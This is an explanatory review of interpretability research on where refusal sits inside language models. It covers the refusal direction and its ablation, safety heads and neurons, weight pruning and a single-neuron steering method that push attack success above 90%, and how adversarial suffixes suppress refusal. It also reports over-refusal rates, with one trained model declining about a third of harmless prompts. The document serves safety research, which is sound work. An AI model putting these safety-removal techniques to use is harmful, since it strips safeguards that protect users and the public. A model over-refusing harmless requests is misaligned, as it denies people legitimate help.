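# Where refusal sits inside language models, and what changes when images, video or speech are added

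## How a model refuses, and what it means for refusal to be localized

A chat model refuses when it declines a request, typically with a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers train models to refuse so that people cannot easily get help with weapons, malware or fraud. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so there must be some internal difference between the prompts the trained model refuses and those it answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, disagree about how localized this difference is. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced it to one direction in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Other researchers attribute refusal to a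 handful of components, or to many parts that duplicate each other's work. The same question applies to models that accept images, video or speech, because many of them contain a language model that had already learned to refuse.

This disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because researchers use "localized" for several different properties and count refusals in several different ways.

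### How developers train a model to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of post-training, the developer supplies prompts with target replies and adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and their target replies are refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which making about 5% of the training examples refusals was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

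Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Some developers also train models on written reasoning that explains why a request is or isn't safe.

The choice of post-training method seems to affect a model's internals as well as its behavior. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied supervised, reasoning-based and preference training to three open models with no prior post-training, using overlapping data. In all three models, supervised and preference training produced similar internal differences between harmful and harmless prompts, while reasoning-based training produced a less similar one. In two of them, reasoning-based training also spread the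 difference gradually through the network, whereas the other methods produced a peak around the middle layers. A finding about where refusal is located in one chat model may therefore not hold for a model with a different training history.

What counts as a refusal has also changed. OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same pyrotechnic details. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reinforcement learning reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the reply's safety and one for its helpfulness. An unsafe reply gets a reward of zero however useful it is, while a polite refusal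 that offers safe alternatives can still score well. Models trained this way often give replies that fall between full compliance and outright refusal, but most interpretability experiments on refusal use open models and classify each reply as either a refusal or not.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers exchange information through it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),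 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its content after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, Attn_k is what the attention part of layer k added, and MLP_k is what its MLP part added. Because these terms are simply added together, researchers can separate them and examine what each component contributed.

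The attention part consists of attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier token positions into the current one. This matters for refusal because the first word of a reply depends on the vector at the last position of the prompt. If the word "malware" appears in the middle of a request, attention heads have to carry some trace of it to that last position before it can influence the reply.

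The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result again. "Neuron" usually means one entry in that longer list, but some studies use the word more broadly. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any single scalar feature inside a layer, including the output channels of the attention part, which gives about a million candidates per model. Two papers that each report a number of "safety neurons" may therefore be counting different objects. Neurons also don't usually have a single function, and many respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers often study directions that run across many neurons.

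A multimodal model adds an encoder and a projector to a language model, which is called the backbone. The encoder turns an image or a sound clip into numerical features, and the projector converts those features into vectors that the backbone can process alongside text tokens. In the vision models that Li and colleagues studied, image and text tokens pass through the same attention layers, so anything in the backbone that produces refusals could in principle respond to both.

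An adapted model is a finished text model with an encoder attached. Six of the ten models in that study are adapted, and developers released the other four as natively multimodal, meaning multimodal from the start. Adapted models also differ in whether the text model is trained further. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) examines five speech models, including DeSTA2.5, whose developers froze the text model's weights and gave it a transcript along with the audio features. Any refusal mechanism in the text model therefore remains unchanged in DeSTA2.5. It is an open question whether the mechanism also stays unchanged when developers continue training the text model.

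### The refusal direction and its removal

To find a refusal direction, a researcher runs a model on two sets of prompts, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and averages within each set. The direction is the difference between the averages:

d = (mean of h over refused prompts) − (mean of h over answered prompts)

Dividing d by its own length gives a vector r of length 1. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compute the difference this way. Arditi and colleagues instead contrasted harmful with harmless instructions. The two contrasts are nearly the same when a model refuses almost everything harmful and almost nothing else, but a difference between two averages picks up anything that separates the sets of prompts. Foo and Lee's harmful prompts were ordinary spoken requests and their benign prompts came from templates,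 so their direction could partly reflect style. When they refitted it using naturally worded benign prompts, the effect of removing it at the same layer fell by about three quarters. They therefore call the direction "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness alone.

Removing a direction from an activation vector h, known as ablating it, takes one line:

h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of h that lies along r, and the formula subtracts it. In a residual stream with only two entries, for example, let h = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Then h·r is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. The part of h along r is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and subtracting it leaves h' = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product h'·r is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing along r remains.

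Both entries changed, even though the second started at zero, because r is not aligned with either axis. The vector also shrank from length 5 to length 4. Foo and Lee rescale the result to its original length, which here would give (4, −3), so that they don't mistake the effect of shortening the vector for the effect of removing the direction. The formula also sets the projection onto r to zero, which may not be its normal value on harmless prompts.

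Ablating a head or a neuron raises the same issue of what to replace it with. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation and consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. Li and colleagues substitute each neuron's average on safe requests, which roughly simulates what would have happened if the prompt had looked safe. Steering is the reverse of ablation. A researcher adds a multiple of r to the activations and checks whether the model starts to refuse.

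### Decodable, necessary, sufficient

Information is decodable if a simple classifier can read it off the activations. Decodability is easy to establish and easy to over-interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a successful classifier shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. A complicated enough classifier can even itself compute the property from unrelated features. In one of Foo and Lee's speech models, a score read from the activations ranked a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen benign one at least 99.7% of the time at every backbone layer they tested. Yet removing the direction at an early layer affected refusal only about one seventieth as much as removing it at a middle layer, even though the information was decodable at both.

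A part of a model is necessary for refusal if removing it stops the model from refusing. The effect is usually a matter of degree, and Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before it. If removing a part cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 30%, the score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67.

A part is sufficient if activating it produces refusal. Arditi and colleagues added their direction to the activations of Gemma 7B while it processed a question about the health benefits of yoga, and the model declined to answer, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This test is looser than the formal one, in which the researcher neutralizes everything outside the part and checks whether the behaviour remains. Adding the direction leaves the rest of the network running, so the refusal also depends on the later layers that turn the direction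 into words.

A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. If a room has two lamps, each bright enough to light it, then each lamp is sufficient but neither is necessary. Someone who tests the lamps only by switching off one at a time, while the other stays on, will wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with the light. The house's main fuse is necessary but not sufficient, because the room goes dark without it, but an intact fuse lights nothing if both lamps are off. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same distinction with logic gates. Restoring components one by one reveals those in an OR arrangement but misses those in an AND arrangement, while removing them one by one does the reverse.

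*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states this formally. Copying a part's activation from one prompt into another tests how much the part differs between the two prompts, while removing the part (ablation) tests how much it contributes on a given prompt. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other, so a part can pass the copying test, which is a test of sufficiency, even if removing it changes nothing. This is expected when parts are redundant. Self-repair in transformers adds to the problem, because other components compensate for the one removed.

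A positive result on sufficiency alone therefore identifies only what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a control handle, and other handles may work equally well. Barez and colleagues argue that a direction that can switch refusal on and off need not be the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete account of it.

### What "localized" can mean

A claim that refusal is localized may mean that refusal occupies few dimensions of the residual stream, depends on few components, happens in few layers, or depends on few weights. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

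The two ideas people confuse most often are dimensions and components. The residual stream is a sum, so each head and each MLP adds its own amount to the projection on r. Suppose sixty components each add 0.05 along r, for a projection of 3. Removing any one of them leaves 2.95, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will find nothing of interest. Subtracting the direction removes all sixty contributions at once. Refusal in this model is one-dimensional but spread over sixty components, so an experiment that finds one direction and an experiment that finds no important head can both be right. Conversely, a single attention head often writes to 64 or 128 dimensions, so one component could carry a signal that no single direction captures.

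Information stays in the residual stream until a later component removes it, so an ablation may have its largest effect at a layer well after the one that produced the signal. Foo and Lee identify where the refusal measure depends on the direction, but do not claim to show where the model computes refusal.

"Few weights" generally means a small fraction of the parameters, which can still be a large number. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that disabled text safety by perturbing roughly 3% of a model's parameters. In a model with eight billion, that would be 240 million, possibly scattered through every layer.

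Training can change where refusal sits in a model and how localized it is, even when the architecture stays the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found the strongest effect on refusal in a single attention head after supervised fine-tuning and in a single MLP after reasoning-based training. After preference training, the effect was spread across MLPs.

### How researchers count refusals

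The easiest way to measure refusal is to search each reply for key phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues use this method but acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense or contains anything harmful. It also misses refusals in unusual wording, so Li and colleagues use a second model to check every reply that contains none of their 17 phrases.

A judge model reads the whole reply and labels it, which handles unusual wording better, but someone has to define refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. This includes replies that refuse and then provide the requested content, but not warnings. The paper also compares seven automatic measures with human labels on 2,250 replies. The best measure agreed with the human labels 95.1% of the time,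 close to the 97.9% agreement between two human annotators.

Even an accurate judge loses information if it has only two labels. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) adds a label for deflection, where a reply changes the subject or the framing without openly declining. In one ablation on Gemma-2-9B, formal refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 75%, but another 15% of replies were deflections. Counting only formal refusals would miss that most of the 25-point drop was deflection rather than compliance.

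Generating and judging thousands of replies takes time, and many experiments look only at the first token. A model assigns every possible next token a raw score z, called a logit. Foo and Lee's first-token margin compares a fixed list of refusal openers ("Sorry", "Unfortunately") with a list of compliance openers ("Sure", "Here"):

G = log Σ e^z (refusal openers) − log Σ e^z (compliance openers)

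A positive G favours refusal. In their main speech model, the average margin on harmful prompts was 6.85, which means the refusal openers together were about 940 times as probable as the compliance openers. Ablation lowered the average to −0.25, close to even odds. The margin is sensitive and quick to compute, but it describes only one token. Its sign matched the labels of full-text judges on 81% of 180 replies, and on 97% of those where the margin was larger than 3 in either direction. Agreement dropped to 70% on replies produced under ablation, where margins are near zero, and these are the replies an ablation experiment needs to classify correctly.

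A large change in the margin may also leave the answer unchanged. In four of the speech models, ablation lowered the margin by similar amounts, between 5.6 and 7.7, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model, 49% in another, 10% in a third and none in the last. Different starting margins may explain part of this variation, since a margin that starts at 13 and falls by 7.7 still strongly favours refusal. That subtraction is only suggestive, because Foo and Lee took the starting values and the changes from separate runs.

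Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. It is not simply the refusal rate turned upside down, since a garbled or useless reply counts as neither a refusal nor a success. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines, and without it attack success is easy to misread, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect score. The results of Nguyen and colleagues for Gemma-2-9B show how much the picture depends on which number one reads:

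| Training | Attack success, StrongREJECT prompts | Attack success, WildJailbreak prompts | Over-refusal, XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Reasoning-based | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Preference training appears to resist attacks best, but the resulting model refuses nearly a third of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Reasoning-based training looks almost as good on one set of attacks but poor on the other. The attack and over-refusal columns are also subject to different errors, because a judge model scored the attacks and a phrase search scored the over-refusals.

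The form of a question can hide refusal from all of these measures. Epifantsev and colleagues gave two open models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open and multiple-choice form. When questions that the models refused most of the time in open form were made multiple choice, the models almost always chose a letter, and they were correct about as often as on questions they never refused. In Llama-3.1-8B the activations changed too. Harmless prompts had a similarity of about 0.03 to the refusal direction, and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. The refused open questions scored 0.11 to 0.12, while their multiple-choice versions scored about 0.035, close to the harmless prompts. The evidence from the other model, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker.

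## The case that refusal is compact

On the compact view, a chat model's refusals depend on a very small part of the network, and disabling that part makes the model comply with harmful requests while leaving it otherwise nearly unchanged. Proponents differ on what that part is. Arditi and colleagues found one direction in the residual stream. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, argue that safety depends on a small subset of attention heads. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that changing a single neuron is enough to undo the effects of safety training, and they reject the common assumption that those effects are spread across the whole network.

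"Nearly unchanged" is essential to the claim because a model that produces gibberish also stops refusing. A drop in refusals means little unless the model still answers ordinary questions about as well as before.

### One direction in thirteen models

Most later work starts from the 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some of the developers had used preference training, and others only fine-tuning. For each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then tested it in both ways described in the previous section.

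To test necessity, they removed the direction, just one of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions, at every layer and token position while the model answered 100 harmful instructions that had not been used to find it. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these instructions. Without the direction they refused far fewer, and a separate classifier confirmed that many of the new replies were unsafe, not just missing the usual refusal phrases. To test sufficiency, they added the direction at one layer while the model answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those too.

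The modification barely changed the models' general ability. Arditi and colleagues compared the modified models with the originals on exam questions (MMLU), school science (ARC) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). In the largest model of each of the five families, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. But these models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some loss there is unsurprising, because the test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

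The Llama-2 results were harder to explain. The table shows attack success on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message).

| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
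| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Once the direction is removed, the system prompt makes little difference to whether Qwen refuses, but in Llama-2 it blocks most of the effect of the removal. If the direction were the only route to refusal, the prompt should make no difference in either model. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the gap. The safest interpretation is that in Llama-2 the direction is the main route to refusal when there is no system prompt, and that written instructions can cause refusal by another route.

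A smaller experiment measured the refusal direction without editing activations, which can create artifacts. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues gave 128 harmful instructions to Qwen 1.8B, each in three versions: plain, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations still pointed strongly along the refusal direction with the random suffix, but with the adversarial one they looked much like those for harmless prompts. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction contributed far less, because they attended to the suffix instead of the request. The experiment covers only one suffix in one small model, but it shows that activation along the direction rises and falls with refusal, and it links the direction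 to particular heads.

Arditi and colleagues presented their findings as an "existence proof" and left open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or no single concept. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found several distinct directions that have similar effects under steering, and *Minionese* (2026) summarizes evidence that harmfulness has its own direction. Researchers still use the single direction as a tool, however. When Epifantsev and colleagues applied it to two newer models in November 2026, they first checked that adding and removing it had the expected effects on both open and multiple-choice questions.

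### A few attention heads

Finding the direction does not show which components of the model produce it. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) started with the components instead, disabling attention heads one at a time in two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5. They scored each head by how much disabling it shifted the model's output probabilities on a given harmful prompt. Because safety-trained models refuse different harmful prompts in very similar ways, they reasoned that a large shift would usually be away from refusal.

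In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling the top-scoring head raised average attack success across three sets of harmful prompts from 0.04 to 0.64. That head is one of 1,024 and holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna, which was less safe to begin with, attack success rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

That score is computed separately for each prompt, so the top head can vary between prompts. Zhou and colleagues built a second score that measures how far removing a head shifts the model's internal representations across a whole set of harmful prompts. Disabling three heads chosen this way, about 0.018% of the parameters, gave an attack success rate of 0.72 in Llama-2-7b-chat. Disabling more heads lowered the success rate because the model began to produce nonsense, which counts as a failure. The researchers also tested each of the 1,024 heads individually and found that most had a negligible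 effect on safety. Disabling the important heads did little harm to scores on standard language tasks.

These numbers depend heavily on what "disabling" means. Zhou and colleagues got them by flattening a head's attention, so that it copied an even average of everything earlier in the prompt instead of picking out particular words. When they shrank heads' outputs almost to zero instead, the dataset-level effect nearly vanished, and attack success rose by 0.03 at most. The two methods also ranked largely different heads at the top. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract the harmful content from a prompt. That may be right, but a flattened head still writes its average into the residual stream, which could disrupt refusal by adding a misleading signal as well as by removing a useful one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that changing one head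 can disrupt refusal than that refusal needs that head's output.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of related models is easier to interpret. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna are separate fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and their ten highest-scoring heads overlapped substantially under either method of disabling heads. Two training runs would be unlikely to produce this overlap by chance, so the base model probably did much to determine which heads scored highest. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the safety-trained model's attention weights with the base model's and changed nothing else. The resulting model was almost as safe as the safety-trained one. Evidently, the heads were already suited to their role in refusal before safety training, and the weights outside attention can hold most of what that training added.

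Huang and colleagues combined the two lines of evidence by looking for the heads that write along the refusal direction. They used 50 harmful prompts and four models, each with between 784 and 1,024 heads. Silencing about 50 of the heads that write most strongly along this direction weakened refusal, and in Llama-2 some of the same heads ranked near the top for every prompt. They also repeated Arditi and colleagues' observation about adversarial suffixes on a wider range of attacks. In each case, the combined contribution of the top eight heads fell when the harmful request was wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. Huang and colleagues regard the concentration of safety in a few heads as a weakness and propose training that spreads it over more of them.

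Fifty heads is about 5% of the total, and many more than Zhou and colleagues' one or three. It is also not far from the number at which the model stops working properly. When Huang and colleagues silenced 150 heads in Qwen, 36% of its replies were vague apologies about not understanding the question. At 200 heads the share was 46%, and around that number the models' outputs generally became very short or incoherent.

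Removing enough heads of any kind will change a model's behavior, so these experiments need a comparison with heads chosen at random. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) made this comparison in models that can write out their reasoning before answering. Removing the heads it identified as supporting refusal reduced refusal significantly more than removing random ones. In other reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that instead suppress refusal, and ablating just 3% of these heads brought the probability of a harmful output below 10%.

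### Neurons and weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest set of weights that a model needs only for safety. They call these weights "neurons", although each is a single entry in a weight matrix. In the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat, setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised attack success from 0 to over 90%. The 7B model's average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

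They got a similar result by dividing the model up differently. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, called ranks here, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one direction in its output. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, disabled refusal but left most of the model's other abilities in place.

Both percentages depend on Wei and colleagues first sparing the weights that ordinary tasks relied on. When they instead removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, regardless of what else those weights did, accuracy fell to about 35% and the model was of little use. The 3% is therefore only the part of the safety mechanism that can be removed without damaging the model's other abilities, and the whole mechanism is larger. Some overlap makes sense, because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can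 refuse it, and it needs the same understanding to answer an innocent question about fraud.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the attention heads that best distinguish harmful from harmless instructions are the ones that matter most for refusal. More than half of the heads in Llama-2-7B-chat carried enough information to separate the two kinds of instruction with over 95% accuracy. But for any given loss in the model's accuracy, removing the heads that separated them best disabled refusal less effectively than removing the isolated weights.

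Safety can also depend on weights other than the ones that now support it. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples can erode a model's refusals, so Wei and colleagues tried freezing the safety-critical weights during such training. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, attack success reached 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with about two thirds of all weights frozen. They attribute this to the training opening new routes around the old mechanism.

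In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the complementary test to removal. They use "neuron" in its usual sense of one entry inside an MLP. They took three base models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma), taught each to follow instructions, and then gave a copy further preference training on harmlessness, so that the two versions of each model differed mainly in safety. They then ran the less safe version while continually replacing the values of some of its neurons with the values those neurons had in the safer version.

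Chen and colleagues restored more than 90% of the safety difference between two versions of a model by overwriting 20,000 neurons in the less safe version with those from the safer one. These neurons made up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, depending on the model. Overwriting the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Safety was measured with a model that scores replies for harm, where lower is safer. On one set of prompts, the less safe Llama-2 went from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly better than the safer version's −11.8. On HarmBench the recovery was less complete, from 5.0 to −8.0, compared with −11.0 for the safer version. This is good evidence that these neurons are enough to restore most of the difference, but it leaves open whether the safer model could do without them.

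When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five different random seeds, more than 95% of the neurons they identified were the same each time. They conclude that safety neurons already exist in the base model and that training teaches the model to use them. Their training method partly guarantees that conclusion. It only scales each neuron's activation up or down, without changing the underlying weights, so it could not have created a new kind of neuron. The experiment does show that scaling existing neurons' activations is enough to make a model much safer. About 15,000 of the safety neurons also mattered for helpfulness, and setting them to the values that suited one goal made the model worse at the other.

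By 2026 researchers were reporting smaller shares of the model. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer to search Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for a compact set of parts. The set they found contained 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons, counting output channels throughout the network as neurons. Removing it raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general ability, a noticeably larger loss than Arditi and colleagues found when they removed a direction.

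Kazemi and colleagues report the most extreme case. In each of seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models, with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters, they found a single neuron, out of hundreds of thousands or more, that they could use to switch refusal off. They define neurons as Chen and colleagues do. On 100 held-out harmful requests, attack success averaged 91.7%, almost the same as the 93.1% from removing the refusal direction at every layer. Holding the neuron at a fixed value lowered MMLU scores by 8.8 points on average, but a version that adapted to each prompt lowered them by only 0.6 points and worked nearly as well.

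Kazemi and colleagues call the neuron "sufficient" because changing it is enough to bypass refusal, whereas sufficiency as defined earlier means that activating a part produces refusal. They push the neuron to a value opposite to its normal response to harmful prompts, often well outside its usual range, so it writes a strong signal against refusal into the residual stream. This is closer to steering than to ablation in the usual sense. It shows that one neuron can override refusal, but a model might well go on refusing if the same neuron were set to zero. In Qwen3-14B, three different neurons each worked on their own, which suggests that several neurons can push against refusal rather than that refusal passes through a single gate.

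The neurons' normal activity is better evidence that they are involved in refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron responds at the end of a question about murdering someone, but not at the end of a question about where to find a murder of crows. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, ranking prompts by this neuron's activation put a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 96.9% of the time. The figure for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, was 97.5%. But these neurons don't respond only to harm. When Kazemi and colleagues ran the models on ordinary text, the neurons in four of the Qwen models responded most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material.

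### Why safety training might produce something compact

It is reasonable to expect safety training to change little inside a model. To predict text well, a base model has to learn a lot about crime, weapons and abuse, including which things people treat as dangerous or forbidden. Safety training then only has to teach it to begin its reply with a refusal when a request involves such things. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2026 conference paper, describes this as an implicit two-way classification, fulfil or refuse, and proposes that a few essential components are enough to establish it. A single direction in the model's activations can represent a yes-or-no decision. Since training adjusts weights that already work, the easiest change may be to connect an existing signal for harm to the words of a refusal.

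Base models offer some support. Kazemi and colleagues found that in the base versions of four of their Qwen3 models, the same neuron already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts. In three of these base models the neuron responded to the harmful words themselves, such as "bomb", whereas in the chat models it responded at the end of the prompt, where it can affect the first word of the reply. Zhou and colleagues' hybrid model, which combines the base model's attention with the chat model's other weights, fits the same account.

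The behavior of models under attack also suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that safety-related features in the middle layers remain substantially active even when an attack succeeds. If recognition and refusal were the same process, they should fail together. It seems that an attack can stop recognition from leading to refusal while leaving the recognition itself largely intact.

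This argument predicts a compact link between recognizing harm and refusing, but it doesn't cover the recognition itself, which presumably draws on much of what the model knows. It also assumes that the link is the same however a developer trains the model. Arditi and colleagues' results from 13 models can't establish that for newer training methods, and the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that the training method does matter. A model trained to give partial answers or safe alternatives can do more than comply or refuse, so a single yes-or-no signal may not be enough for it.

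### Where refusal can be removed and where it is computed

Careful proponents of the compact view do not claim that a model computes refusal where researchers can remove it. Arditi and colleagues subtracted their "refusal direction" at every layer, so their main experiment could not show where the direction comes from. They use the name to describe what the direction does.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced how the refusal direction forms in four models of roughly 2 billion to 24 billion parameters. They first removed the direction from the residual stream at one layer, which is the usual intervention. They then removed it instead from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks, before those outputs joined the residual stream. To reproduce 88% to 101% of the original effect, they had to do this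 for 28% to 48% of the earlier blocks.

Siu and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal is not diffuse, which is reasonable because most of the blocks turned out to be unnecessary. The main set still contains a third of the blocks on average, though, which is a lot for a signal that one subtraction can erase. Steering only the leftover blocks gave attack success rates of 1.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, but 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so part of that model's signal lies outside the main set. Attention supplies most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts, while the MLP contributions are more spread out and sometimes oppose the refusal direction.

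The difference between removing and computing may also explain why two studies found safety heads in different layers. Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early layers, and Huang and colleagues in the middle and later ones. Zhou and colleagues looked for heads whose removal changes the model's response to a harmful prompt. A head that detects dangerous words early on would qualify even if it wrote nothing along the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues counted only what heads write along that direction, which would favor later heads that pass on a result other components have already computed. The two groups could be describing different stages of one process, but testing this would require disabling the early heads and checking whether the later ones stop writing along the refusal direction.

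## The case that refusal is plural and redundant

The opposing view is that refusal is both plural and redundant. It is plural if several distinct signals inside a model can each switch it on or off, and redundant if the model still refuses after losing a part that normally contributes. A model could have either property without the other. Several directions could control refusal without compensating for one another's loss, or dozens of interchangeable components could all write to a single direction.

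Arditi and colleagues' main result is compatible with both claims, because it shows only that their direction is a good place to intervene.

### More than one direction

A difference between two averages gives one direction for each layer and token position, so this method could not have found several at once. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its replies to harmless ones.

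Removing the optimized directions they found in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models had smaller side effects than removing the average-based ones. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the average-based direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized one lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the optimized directions. At least some of the TruthfulQA loss that Arditi and colleagues reported is therefore avoidable.

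Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It starts from a few directions b at right angles to one another and contains every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

A three-dimensional refusal cone is like the corner of a room, where two edges run along the floor and one runs up the wall. Any arrow from the corner into the room is a mixture of those three edges, and adding the corresponding direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. An arrow pointing backwards through a wall needs a negative amount of some edge, so it lies outside the cone and might weaken refusal.

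The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the higher-dimensional cones contained more directions that worked poorly. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

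Directions at right angles can still affect each other through later layers, so five dimensions need not mean five mechanisms. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, one for each of two directions, and currently holds (4, 1). A later layer adds half of the first entry to the second, which gives (4, 3). If a researcher removes the first direction before that layer, the layer has nothing to add and the result is (0, 1), so the second entry ends at 1 instead of 3. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models, where removing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers even though the two were at right angles.

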